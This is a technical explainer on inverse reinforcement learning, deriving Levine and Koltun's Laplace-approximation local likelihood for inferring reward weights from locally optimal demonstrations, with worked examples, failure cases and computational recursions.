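# Inferring rewards from locally optimal demonstrations with the Laplace approximation

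## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives a score to each situation and action. In the forward problem, a planner takes a reward function and searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. IRL instead starts from a demonstration, which is an observed sequence of actions and the states they lead to, and looks for the reward function that the demonstrator was trying to maximise. Control engineers often call this inverse optimal control.

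One reason to infer a reward function from demonstrations is that it is hard to write one by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but that leaves out how much room it should keep in front and behind, and each omission means more tuning. Recordings of people merging well are easier to get. Another reason is that a reward function carries over to new situations better than a copy of the behaviour. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robot that has memorised an expert's turns across a city has no turn to copy at an intersection the expert never visited, but a robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can still plan a route.

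Economists have worked on a closely related problem for decades, inferring preferences from choices to predict how people would respond to an untried tax or regulation (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences, estimated from 110 million trips.

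### States, actions and features

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) study a simple version of the problem. The state xₜ contains whatever affects what happens next, which for a car means its position, orientation and velocities. The action uₜ is what the demonstrator controls at step t, such as the pedals and the steering. A known function F gives the next state, xₜ = F(xₜ₋₁, uₜ). The dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The task lasts a fixed number of steps T, called the horizon.

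Once the starting state x₀ is fixed, the actions u = (u₁, …, u_T) settle the whole trajectory. Total reward is therefore a function of the actions alone:

r(u) = Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ).

The reward at each step is usually a weighted sum of features, r = Σₖ θₖ fₖ. The features fₖ are quantities the analyst picks in advance. For simulated driving, Levine and Koltun used speed, deviation from the lane centre, and closeness to other cars on each side. Inferring the reward then means finding the weights θₖ. If the analyst supplied no feature for a preference, that preference can affect the result only by distorting the weights on the other features.

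### Why exact optimality is too strict

One simple rule is to look for weights under which no other trajectory scores higher than the demonstration. But setting every weight to zero always satisfies this rule, since all trajectories then tie. The rule also rejects the true weights if the demonstrator makes even a small mistake, because another trajectory then scores higher under them.

An invented commuter has three ways to work. The motorway takes 10 minutes and has a toll of 4 euros, while the main road takes 12 minutes and the side streets take 13, both toll-free. The analyst wants to infer the penalty a that the commuter puts on a minute and the penalty b on a euro, neither of them negative. One morning the commuter takes the side streets. If the analyst assumes this choice is optimal, 13a can be no greater than 12a, so a must be zero. The analyst would then conclude from a single lost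 minute that the commuter places no value on time. If the side streets also cost a euro, only the all-zero reward would make the choice optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection against methods that seek a reward making the demonstration better than every alternative by a clear margin. They add that the demonstrator may not have made a mistake. The analyst's model may leave out something the demonstrator was responding to, such as roadworks, and the recorded behaviour will then look imperfect under every reward the model can express.

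### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues replaced the rule with a probability. In their maximum-entropy model, the chance that a demonstrator produces the actions u is proportional to the exponential of total reward:

P(u | x₀) = exp(r(u)) / Z.

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(r) over all trajectories available from x₀, or the integral when actions are continuous. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the commuter's penalties are one unit per minute and one unit per euro.

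| Route | Minutes | Toll (euros) | Total reward | exp(r), in millionths | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 12 | 0 | −12 | 6.14 | 0.665 |
| Side streets | 13 | 0 | −13 | 2.26 | 0.245 |
| Motorway | 10 | 4 | −14 | 0.83 | 0.090 |

Here Z is 9.24 millionths. The best route is the most likely, but the commuter takes the side streets on about one morning in four, so observing that choice once no longer forces the inferred value of time to zero. The weights can be recovered from the route frequencies over many mornings. The commuter takes the main road 2.72 times as often as the side streets, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, which is the penalty for the one extra minute.

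The probabilities depend on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. Doubling both penalties raises the main road's probability to 0.867 and lowers the motorway's to 0.016. A demonstrator with large weights rarely strays from the best trajectory, while one with small weights is nearly indifferent between trajectories. Levine and Koltun describe behaviour in this model as more deterministic when the stakes are high and more random when the choices have similar value.

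Ziebart and colleagues derive the exponential form by maximizing entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature totals seen in the demonstrations, and they choose the one with the greatest entropy because it assumes nothing beyond those averages. For deterministic dynamics, that distribution has exactly the form above. It is normalized over whole trajectories, so equally good trajectories are equally likely. In an example from their paper, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities junction by junction gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each, only because of where the road forks.

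Researchers still build on the model. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses it over several alternatives because it does not assume the expert acts optimally, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from the same formula.

### Why the partition function is the obstacle

To fit the weights, the analyst looks for those that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of the probability has two parts:

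log P(u | x₀) = r(u) − log Z.

The first part is easy to compute because it needs only the feature totals along the demonstration. The second depends on everything else the demonstrator could have done. If the commuter had a fourth route exactly as good as the main road, the probability of the side streets would drop from 0.245 to 0.147, although nothing about that trip would have changed. Z can't be left out, because changing the weights can raise r(u) without limit, whether or not the alternatives gain just as much, and only Z accounts for the rewards of the alternatives.

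Summing over three routes is easy, but two options at each of 50 successive junctions already give about 10¹⁵ routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination one state at a time, a method related to value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. This was practical for their data, taxi trips on a Pittsburgh road network of about 300,000 segments, though even there they sped up the computation by counting only a smaller class of reasonably good paths.

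The calculation is harder still for continuous problems, because the analyst has to lay a grid over the states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A robot arm with four joints has eight such variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint. At 50 grid points per variable, that makes about 4 × 10¹³ states. The analyst also has to recompute Z for each new set of weights the fitting procedure tries, because Z changes with the reward. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) call estimating Z the main computational challenge of the model, and note that exact calculation is practical only in small, discrete domains.

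### Local and global optimality

One reason to look for a substitute for Z is the computation it requires. Another is that people can be good at local decisions without finding the best overall plan. Levine and Koltun describe a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a needlessly long route. Braking a little later or steering a little wider would make the drive worse, even though a different route would make it much better.

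This drive is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the trajectory raises its total reward. It is not globally optimal, because some other feasible trajectory has a higher total reward. Every globally optimal trajectory is also locally optimal, so local optimality is the weaker assumption about a demonstrator. Real drivers do not meet even this weaker standard exactly, so the realistic assumption is that the demonstration lies near a local optimum.

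The difference matters considerably for inference, because Z counts every route across town as an alternative that the driver rejected. If the driver did compare routes, the detour is good evidence against any reward that favours short trips, and ignoring it discards information. But if the driver knew only one route and concentrated on driving it well, the detour carries no information about the value of a short trip, and a model that treats it as a choice will distort the weights to explain it. The smooth turns are informative in either case.

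### Gradient and Hessian

The first and second derivatives of total reward at a trajectory show whether it is locally optimal. Suppose the driver chooses only how far down the road to turn right, a distance u measured in tens of metres. There are side streets at u = 1 and u = 5, and the second leads to the shorter route. Total reward has a local maximum at each street. It is 8 − 2(u − 1)² near the first and 10 − 2(u − 5)² near the second, and it is lower between them, where turning would put the car on the pavement.

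The first derivative, or gradient, is the slope of the hill. A driver who turns at u = 0.5, five metres too early for the first street, is at a point where the gradient is +2, so turning slightly later would help. At u = 1 the gradient is zero. The second derivative measures how the slope changes, and on this hill it is −4 throughout. The minus sign means the ground curves downward, as at a peak. At the bottom of a valley, where the slope can also be zero, the sign would be plus. The size of the second derivative gives the sharpness of the peak, which is needed along with the slope to find the distance to the top. A driver facing a gradient of +2 is half a unit from the top of this hill, but would be only an eighth of a unit from the top of a hill with second derivative −16.

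A demonstration with 100 time steps and two controls contains 200 numbers, so the gradient g is a list of 200 slopes, one for each control at each step. The Hessian H is the 200-by-200 table of second derivatives, which also records how changing one action alters the benefit of changing another. The condition that the second derivative be negative becomes the condition that H be negative definite, meaning that total reward curves downward in every direction, including directions that change several actions at once. Checking each action separately is not enough, because braking later and steering more sharply may each make a turn worse but together make it better. A trajectory is locally optimal if g is zero and H is negative definite.

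The two peaks in the example both have a gradient of zero and a second derivative of −4, although the second is two units higher. Measurements at the first street cannot show that the second exists. The maximum-entropy model, by contrast, makes a turn at the second street e² (about 7.4) times as probable as a turn at the first.

Researchers have dealt with the partition function Z in three ways. Levine and Koltun use the Laplace approximation, which extrapolates the reward from g and H at the demonstration and so turns Z into a Gaussian integral with a known answer. Others estimate Z globally, including trajectories far from the demonstration, either by value iteration or by sampling, as Finn and colleagues do in guided cost learning. A third group uses no likelihood and looks for weights under which the demonstration comes closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimum, such as a gradient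 of zero.

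## The case for a local likelihood, and what its gradient and Hessian mean

Most inverse methods before 2012 solved the forward problem repeatedly. The analyst guessed some weights, computed the behaviour they implied, compared it with the demonstration and adjusted the weights, so learning a reward took far more computation than planning with one. Levine and Koltun's method doesn't need a planner, because its likelihood uses only the gradient and Hessian of total reward at the demonstration the analyst already has.

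If a four-joint robot arm makes a movement of 100 steps, the demonstration contains 400 torques and the Hessian has 160,000 entries, far fewer than the about 4 × 10¹³ points in a grid over the arm's states. The slowest step in evaluating the likelihood is solving a system of 400 linear equations, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Levine and Koltun also give faster approximate versions for long demonstrations.

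Earlier methods had avoided the loop, but they had drawbacks. Dvijotham and Todorov's method learns a value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each state, and the analyst has to supply the building blocks for it. Levine and Koltun object that good building blocks of this kind are hard to construct and do not carry over from one domain to another. Methods for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards were also fast, but they fitted the coefficients of a quadratic around one path, and those coefficients do not determine the reward elsewhere. Levine and Koltun's method also uses a quadratic, but only as an intermediate step, computed from the features and their weights. The weights give a reward wherever the features are defined.

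Levine and Koltun also argue that considering only trajectories near the demonstration can help inference, because the demonstration then need not be globally optimal. Searching locally is a drawback in planning, where a trajectory optimiser, a common tool for the forward problem, improves a trajectory in small steps and stops at the first local optimum it reaches, even if a better one exists. When a demonstration is globally optimal, a local method does not use that fact, and Levine and Koltun concede that methods which do can infer more from each demonstration.

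### Deriving the likelihood

The starting point is the maximum-entropy model, with the partition function written out. Let δ stand for a change to the demonstrated actions, so that u + δ is an alternative the demonstrator could have chosen:

P(u | x₀) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(u + δ)) dδ.

The integral is hard because r can have any shape. Levine and Koltun replace r with its second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration, which is the quadratic with the same height, slope and curvature at that point:

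r(u + δ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here gᵀδ multiplies each slope by the change in its action and adds up the results, and δᵀHδ does the same for every pair of actions. Substituting this into the integral puts a factor exp(r(u)) in the denominator, where it cancels the one in the numerator:

P(u | x₀) ≈ 1 / ∫ exp(gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ) dδ.

The height of total reward at the demonstration has now dropped out, and only its slope and curvature remain. The next step is to complete the square, which gathers everything that depends on δ into a single term:

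gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ = ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀ H (δ + H⁻¹g) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives back the left. The last term does not depend on δ, so it comes out of the integral as a constant factor. What stays inside is a Gaussian bell curve with its centre at δ = −H⁻¹g. If H is negative definite, the area under it has a known value,

∫ exp(½ yᵀHy) dy = (2π)^(d/2) / √|−H|,

where d is the number of individual actions (400 for the robot arm) and |−H| is the determinant of −H. Putting the pieces together gives

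P(u | x₀) ≈ exp(½ gᵀH⁻¹g) · √|−H| · (2π)^(−d/2),

and taking the logarithm gives the local likelihood:

L = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The minus sign inside the determinant matters because −H is positive definite at a peak, so its determinant is positive, whereas |H| is negative whenever d is odd. A program that computes log|H| instead of log|−H| will therefore fail for an odd number of actions, even though it works for an even number.

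Statisticians usually apply the Laplace approximation at the peak of a distribution. Levine and Koltun apply it at the demonstration, so they never have to find the peak.

For the driver who turned right at u = 0.5, five metres before the first side street, the gradient is 2 and the second derivative is −4, so L = −0.5 + 0.693 − 0.919 = −0.726, a probability density of 0.484. As a check, a Gaussian centred on the first street with variance ¼ has exactly this density at 0.5. The second street does not affect this result, even though its peak is higher. If the partition function counted both hills, the density would be 0.058, about eight times lower. So the local likelihood is best understood as the probability of these actions given that the driver was already aiming for this street. Levine and Koltun mean this when they say the approximation assumes that the demonstrator performs a local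 optimisation instead of global planning.

Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on this reading. They study drivers merging from a ramp, who first decide whether to go ahead of another car or behind it and then merge. They group the demonstrations by that decision and use the local likelihood to fit separate weights to each group. They model the decision itself with a second maximum-entropy model over just the two options. This approach suits a likelihood that describes one local optimum at a time, but the analyst has to know the options beforehand.

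### The gradient term measures reward left unclaimed

Someone standing at the demonstration, knowing only g and H, could try to improve it by jumping straight to the top of the quadratic. This jump, −H⁻¹g, is called a Newton step, after Newton's method of optimisation. The quadratic predicts that it will raise total reward by

gᵀ(−H⁻¹g) + ½ (H⁻¹g)ᵀH(H⁻¹g) = −½ gᵀH⁻¹g,

which is never negative when H is negative definite. The first term of L is this predicted gain with its sign reversed. For every unit of reward that the demonstrator could have picked up nearby and did not, the log likelihood drops by one unit. Numerical optimisers use the same quantity to decide when they are close enough to a peak to stop.

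Levine and Koltun explain the term more loosely, saying that the size of the gradient shows how close the demonstration is to a local peak. But that distance also depends on how sharp the peak is. For the same gradient, a sharper peak is closer, so the demonstration misses less reward.

With more than one action, the gradient can also point at the wrong action. Suppose someone gives a cart two pushes, u₁ and u₂, and it moves forward by u₁ + u₂. The cart should end up at position 3, and each push costs its own square:

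r = −(u₁ + u₂ − 3)² − u₁² − u₂².

The best choice is to push by 1 both times. Suppose the demonstrator instead pushes by 1 and then by 0.5. The gradient is (1, 2), so a harder push at either step would have increased the reward. Its first entry is positive, even though the first push was exactly right, only because the cart fell short in the end. The Hessian has −4 on its diagonal and −2 off it, since a harder push at one step makes a harder push at the other less useful. The Newton step, which uses both the gradient and the Hessian, is (0, 0.5), so it leaves the first push unchanged and corrects the second. The predicted gain in reward is 0.5, which is exact because this reward is quadratic.

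Park and Levine, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, which applies the method to recordings of human running, write the likelihood one time step at a time. Apart from a constant, the contribution of step t is

½ Q_uᵀ Q_uu⁻¹ Q_u + ½ log|−Q_uu|.

Q is the value of an action when the demonstrator can still adjust everything that follows, and Q_u and Q_uu are its first and second derivatives with respect to that action. For the cart's first push, Q_u is 0 and Q_uu is −3. For the second, they are 2 and −4, so the entire half-unit of unclaimed reward comes from the second push. The curvature terms add up to ½ log 3 + ½ log 4 = ½ log 12, and 12 is the determinant of −H, so the contributions from the two steps add up to L exactly. An analyst can use this form to find the steps in a long demonstration that a candidate reward fails to explain.

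### The curvature term measures how much room the alternatives had

The remaining two terms of L combine into −log V, where V = (2π)^(d/2) / √|−H|. V is the effective amount of room on top of the hill, meaning the volume of a flat-topped block with the same height and the same total as the bell. For the driver it is 1.25 units, or about 12.5 metres of road. The approximate probability of the demonstration is then

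exp(−unclaimed reward) / V.

A demonstration is more probable at a steep peak of the reward than on a flat hilltop, because fewer other action sequences are nearly as good. This is why Levine and Koltun say that the fit favours rewards with small gradients and large negative Hessians at the demonstration. Sun and colleagues, who work with costs instead of rewards, interpret the fit the same way, with the sign of the Hessian reversed. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents, uses the same expansion because it models the reward's curvature. It calls this more advanced than the method of Kuderer and colleagues, who represented the distribution by weighted spikes at the observed data points.

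Because the determinant multiplies the curvatures in all directions, one direction with zero curvature makes V infinite. For example, if none of the features depends on steering, all steering actions are equally good and the approximate probability falls to zero. A penalty on the square of each action prevents this. Levine and Koltun use this penalty in their robot-arm and navigation tasks, and Park and Levine use a separate penalty for the torque at each joint.

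Neither part of the likelihood is usable without the other. Suppose the analyst multiplies all the weights by a factor c. The unclaimed reward G becomes cG, the curvatures also grow by a factor of c, and

L = −cG + (d/2) log c + constant.

With only the gradient term, the best c would be zero, a trivial solution that exact optimality also always allows. With only the curvature term, L would rise with c without limit, and it would be highest for the features that curve most strongly at the demonstration, even if the demonstration were well below the peak. With both terms, L is greatest at c = d/(2G), where the unclaimed reward equals d/2. Under the fitted reward, the demonstrator therefore gives up half a unit of reward per action, or 200 units for the arm with its 400 torques. If the demonstration is exactly at a peak, however, G is zero and L still rises with c without limit.

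### Two weights from two demonstrations

An invented example with one action can be solved by hand. The demonstrator is drawn towards u = 2 by one consideration and towards u = 0 by another:

r(u) = −w₁(u − 2)² − w₂u².

The analyst observes two demonstrations, 1.4 and 1.6, and wants to find w₁ and w₂. The derivatives are

g = −2w₁(u − 2) − 2w₂u,  H = −2(w₁ + w₂).

The peak is at u = 2w₁/(w₁ + w₂), where g is zero. The variance around the peak is −1/H, or 1/(2(w₁ + w₂)). The position of the peak depends only on the ratio of the weights, and the variance depends only on their sum.

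The probabilities of several demonstrations multiply, so their log likelihoods add. Here the sum is a Gaussian log likelihood, which is highest when the model's mean and variance match those of the data. The mean of the demonstrations is 1.5, so w₁/(w₁ + w₂) = 0.75. Each demonstration lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01 and w₁ + w₂ = 50. This gives w₁ = 37.5 and w₂ = 12.5.

At these weights the gradient is +10 at 1.4 and −10 at 1.6, and H is −100. A Newton step from either point is 0.1 long and leads to 1.5. Each demonstration earns half a unit less reward than is available at 1.5, as expected for one action. The table compares the solution with other weights, with each quantity summed over both demonstrations.

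| w₁ | w₂ | Peak | Unclaimed reward | ½ log\|−H\|, summed | L, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.61 | 1.77 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.61 | 0.77 |
| 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| 375 | 125 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 6.91 | −4.93 |

Moving the peak to 1.6 fits one demonstration perfectly but worsens the fit to the other by more than it improves the first. Weights ten times smaller put both demonstrations very close to the maximum reward, but they predict demonstrations scattered far more widely than these two. Weights ten times larger predict demonstrations within a few hundredths of 1.5, so the observed errors greatly reduce their likelihood.

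The ratio of the weights is more trustworthy than their size here, because the variance estimate uses only two observations. The usual small-sample correction doubles the variance to 0.02, which halves the weights to 18.75 and 6.25 but leaves their ratio at three to one.

### A feature that exploits the curvature term

The curvature term has a weakness that Levine and Koltun do not discuss. A feature with a narrow peak at the demonstration has zero slope and very large curvature there. Giving it weight increases |−H| without adding to the gradient, so both parts of the likelihood improve.

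For the driver who turned at u = 0.5, again leaving out the second street, suppose the analyst's features include a bump centred on that spot, exp(−(u − 0.5)²/(2 × 0.01²)), which is about 10 centimetres from centre to shoulder on the road. Giving the bump a weight of 1 adds at most one unit of reward, but it changes the second derivative at the demonstration from −4 to −10,004. The density there under the local likelihood rises from 0.484 to 39.9, while the exact density under the same new reward is 1.29.

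The error arises because the quadratic extends the sharp curvature at the top of the bump indefinitely, so the surrounding hill appears to drop steeply on both sides. The driver would turn within 20 centimetres of that spot 95 percent of the time under the quadratic model, but less than 4 percent of the time under the exact model.

An exact likelihood can also overfit with a feature like this, but a bump high enough to attract most of the probability makes the other demonstrations less probable. The local likelihood has no such penalty, because a narrow bump at one demonstration leaves the gradient and Hessian at the others unchanged. It is therefore safer to choose features before seeing the demonstrations and to keep them broad compared with the scatter between demonstrations.

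The danger is greatest when the features adapt to the data. In a nonlinear version of their method, Levine and Koltun represent the reward with a Gaussian process, which interpolates smoothly between learned reward values at points on the demonstrated trajectories. They also learn how quickly the interpolation may vary. They add a prior, which is a penalty on the likelihood, so that the reward will depend on few features. The prior also makes rapid variation less likely, which discourages narrow bumps.

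### When the formula is exact

The two-weight example involved no approximation. If total reward is quadratic in the actions, the second-order expansion matches it everywhere, so the local likelihood equals the exact one for any demonstration, provided that H is negative definite and the actions have no limits. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, notes that linear dynamics with a quadratic cost meet these conditions, since the true distribution is then Gaussian.

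A reward can be quadratic in the state without being quadratic in the actions. For example, a car's sideways position depends on the sine of its heading, so a penalty on the squared distance from the lane centre is not quadratic in the steering.

For other rewards, the quadratic approximation's accuracy depends on how close the demonstration is to the peak. One example is a reward shaped like exp(−u²/2), similar to the Gaussian features that Levine and Koltun use in several tasks. The table compares the reward a demonstration misses at different distances from the peak with the amount the approximation predicts.

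| Distance from the peak | True unclaimed reward | Predicted unclaimed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.147 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.675 | none: the curve bends upward |

At a distance of 0.9, the hill has almost stopped curving downward, so the quadratic is very wide, its peak lies far beyond the real one, and the prediction is more than four times too large. The approximation therefore suits skilled demonstrators better than clumsy ones. If the feature has a weight of 100, the demonstrator will usually stay within about 0.1 of the top, where the error is negligible. With a weight of 1, typical demonstrations land where the formula is badly off or undefined.

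### Valleys and saddles

The derivation breaks down in the last row of the table. If total reward curves upward in some direction, the quadratic rises without limit in that direction and its integral is infinite. Levine and Koltun point out that the log determinant is undefined when the determinant of −H is not positive, and describe this as a demonstration lying in a valley instead of on a peak. The problem also occurs on the outer slope of an ordinary hill, where the reward curves upward too, as it does here at 1.5.

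The determinant alone does not always reveal the problem, because each direction of upward curvature contributes a negative factor to |−H|, and two negative factors multiply to a positive one. Suppose there are three actions and the second derivatives are 4, 4 and −4, with no interaction between them. This is a saddle, where total reward rises in two directions and falls in the third. Yet |−H| is 64, the same as at a peak with −4 in all three directions, and if the gradient is zero, L is the same as well. Where the gradient is not zero, the gradient term can even be positive, so that being on a slope increases L.

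A program should therefore check that −H is positive definite, not only that its determinant is positive. Levine and Koltun begin the search with a temporary extra feature that makes −H positive definite for every demonstration. If the weights then change gradually, they cannot reach a saddle of this kind without first making the determinant zero, where L falls to minus infinity. A large jump in the weights could still skip that point and reach such a saddle.

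### Limits on the actions

Real actions have limits, and a demonstrator at a limit can be acting optimally even when the gradient is far from zero. Levine and Koltun do not treat this case. Suppose a driver in a hurry holds the accelerator to the floor, at u = 1, and total reward is −w(u − 3)², so the driver would use three times the available power if the car had it. At the demonstration g is 4w and H is −2w, so their formula counts 4w of missed reward, none of which the car could deliver. The likelihood is then highest at w = ⅛, which would lead an analyst to conclude that the driver hardly cares about speed.

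If the integral covered only the actions the car allows, the likelihood would rise steadily with w, because a driver with a stronger preference would spend more time at the limit. The local formula therefore makes strong evidence for a preference look like evidence for a weak one.

Adding a second feature, such as a fuel penalty −w₂u², can make matters worse, because the formula can then bring the gradient to zero by making w₂ twice the weight on speed. The driver would appear to be balancing speed against fuel, when only the floor of the car stopped them from pressing the pedal further. Leaving actions at their limits out of g and H would avoid this false conclusion, but it would also discard any evidence those actions give about the driver's preferences.

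Limits that the demonstrator stays clear of do not show up in the local likelihood. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* illustrates this with a simulated autonomous vehicle on a road with penalized boundaries. The boundaries do not affect the most probable trajectory, so they do not affect a Gaussian built around it, and the sampled trajectories spread sideways as if there were no boundaries. When the sampler recomputed the approximation after each step, the boundaries did affect the trajectories, which separated into two lanes. In the inverse problem, a boundary penalty that is flat at the demonstration adds nothing to g or H, so the local likelihood contains no information about its weight.

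### Features without useful derivatives

The formula also needs smooth features. Levine and Koltun require them to be differentiable with respect to the states and actions. If analytic derivatives are unavailable, the analyst can estimate them from small changes in the inputs, but features with sudden jumps still suit the method poorly.

A collision penalty that is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise has zero slope on both sides of the jump, so under the Laplace approximation, a demonstration that narrowly avoids an obstacle looks the same as one that passes far from it. A penalty proportional to the distance from a target, −w|u − c|, has a slope but no curvature away from the target. The approximation then takes the logarithm of zero, although the exact likelihood is a simple distribution that falls off exponentially on either side of c.

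Robot arms working among objects present several of these difficulties at once. In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015) used about 100 binary features, most of them based on distances to objects. Such features would give a local likelihood almost no information. The team instead learned the weights on a coarse graph of arm positions, where the maximum-entropy model needs no derivatives, and then smoothed the resulting paths.

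Byravan and colleagues also object that obstacles divide the good trajectories into separate groups, and that a robot in a new situation has no demonstration around which to build the quadratic. The second objection concerns using the reward after it has been learned, and does not make the estimated weights wrong, since any planner can use them, including a global one. But although the local likelihood lets the analyst avoid solving the forward problem during learning, the analyst still has to solve it for each new situation the robot faces.

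## Computing and fitting the local likelihood

Fitting the weights means evaluating L for each set of weights the search tries. The demonstration stays the same, so the analyst computes the derivatives of each feature only once. After that, g and H are weighted sums of these stored derivatives. Most of the computation goes into solving Hh = g for h and finding the determinant of −H. That work grows with the cube of the number of actions, so a demonstration ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much computation. Levine and Koltun cut this to about ten times as much by treating the dynamics as linear near the demonstration.

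### Separating the effects of actions and states

An action changes total reward directly, for example through the fuel a car burns, and also indirectly, by changing the states that follow. The gradient is the sum of the two effects:

g = r_u + J r_x.

Here r_u contains the slopes of the reward with respect to the actions when the states stay fixed, and r_x contains its slopes with respect to the states. The Jacobian J converts one into the other. Its entries give the amount by which each state variable changes when an action changes slightly. The Hessian has a similar form, with one extra term:

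H = r_uu + J r_xx Jᵀ + D.

The matrices r_uu and r_xx contain the reward's second derivatives. They consist of small blocks, one per time step, because the reward at each step depends only on the state and action at that step. D comes from the curvature of the dynamics and is the product of the second derivatives of the states with respect to the actions and the slopes r_x. Levine and Koltun drop D because it has no block structure, since the final state can depend on every pair of earlier actions.

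D is zero when the dynamics are linear, so dropping it amounts to linearizing the dynamics around the demonstration. The gradient stays exact because it uses only first derivatives.

An invented example illustrates the error. A driver crossing a car park picks a heading u and drives 10 metres, which moves the car 10 sin u metres sideways. A heading of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) moves it 4.8 metres sideways. If the reward is minus the squared distance from a bay 5 metres to the side, the part of H that the fast method keeps is −154 and the part it drops is −2. If the bay is 8 metres to the side, the dropped part is −31. The approximation is therefore worst when a demonstrator stops well short of what the state features favour, as happens when the reward penalises effort. In their experiments, Levine and Koltun found that keeping D gave similar results. They also consider the exact calculation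 quite feasible for demonstrations of moderate length.

### The backward recursion for the gradient

Two small matrices describe the linearised dynamics at each step. Aₜ gives the effect of the previous state on xₜ, and Bₜ gives the effect of the action uₜ. An action at step s reaches a later state at step t through Bₛ and then through every A in between, so the blocks of J are

Jₛ,ₜ = Bₛᵀ if t = s,  Jₛ,ₜ = Jₛ,ₜ₋₁ Aₜᵀ if t > s,

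and zero if t comes before s, because actions cannot change the past.

Levine and Koltun report in an erratum on their paper's project page that the published equation for this Jacobian has the wrong indices. The error is easy to confirm because the equation defines some blocks in terms of themselves. The version above follows from the chain rule. The published recursion for the gradient has a similar error. It gives the quantity carried from one step to the next the index t + 1, but the calculation runs backwards, so the index should be t − 1. Anyone implementing the method can use the corrected indices or start from the MATLAB code on the project page.

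The program never has to build J. It starts at the last step with z_T = 0 and works back to the first, computing

(J r_x)ₜ = Bₜᵀ(r_x,ₜ + zₜ),  zₜ₋₁ = Aₜᵀ(r_x,ₜ + zₜ).

The quantity z is the slope of the total later reward with respect to the current state. In the earlier example, the cart should reach position 3 but gets pushes of 1 and 0.5, and each push lowers the reward by its square. The position is the sum of the pushes so far, so A and B are both 1. The cart ends at 1.5, where the slope of −(x − 3)² is 3.

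- At step 2, nothing comes later, so the effect through the states is 3. The direct slope of the effort cost is −1, which gives a gradient of 2. The recursion carries the slope of 3 back to step 1.
- At step 1, the position has no reward of its own, so the effect through the states is the 3 carried back. The direct slope is −2, which gives a gradient of 1.

This gives g = (1, 2), the same as differentiating total reward directly. If the cart rolled halfway back to its starting point between the pushes, A₂ would be ½. The cart would then end at 1, where the slope is 4, and only half of that slope would carry back to the first push, so the gradient would be (0, 3).

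### The equivalent linear-quadratic problem

A control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward is called a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem. The textbook chapter *LQR* describes solutions to this problem as among the most effective and widely used methods in robotics and control design. Without D, the local likelihood is exactly the maximum-entropy likelihood of an LQR problem. The matrices Aₜ and Bₜ give its dynamics, and the slopes and second derivatives of the reward at the demonstration give its linear and quadratic reward terms.

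An LQR solver also works backwards, but it allows the later actions to adjust. Let a be a change in the cart's position after the first push and b a change in the second push. Leaving out constants, the reward for the final position and the second push changes by

3(a + b) − (a + b)² − b − b².

As a function of b, this is a parabola with second derivative −4 and a peak at b = (1 − a)/2. If the demonstrator adjusts the second push this way, the change in reward becomes ½ + 2a − ½a². The effort of the first push adds −2a − a², for a total of ½ − (3/2)a². This total peaks at a = 0, so b = ½, which matches the Newton step found earlier.

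This recursion carries back a slope of 2, rather than the gradient recursion's 3, because a better second push would make up part of the shortfall. The second derivatives, −3 and −4, are those in Park and Levine's step-by-step form of the likelihood. They also determine whether −H is positive definite, which the determinant alone does not. It is positive definite exactly when, at every step, the second derivative is negative or, with several controls, the matrix of second derivatives is negative definite.

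Levine and Koltun's main algorithm finds h differently, in two passes. The first runs from the last step to the first and expresses the change in each state in terms of the change in the state before it. The second runs forward and computes the values. Levine and Koltun suggest that the LQR version may be easier to program, although it needs an extra recursion for the derivatives of the reward's Hessians.

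### The gradient with respect to the weights

To improve the weights, the analyst needs the derivative of L with respect to each of them. If gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and Hessian of feature k, summed along the demonstration, then

∂L/∂θₖ = hᵀgₖ − ½ hᵀHₖh + ½ tr(H⁻¹Hₖ),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a parameter that enters the reward nonlinearly, gₖ and Hₖ become the derivatives of g and H with respect to that parameter.

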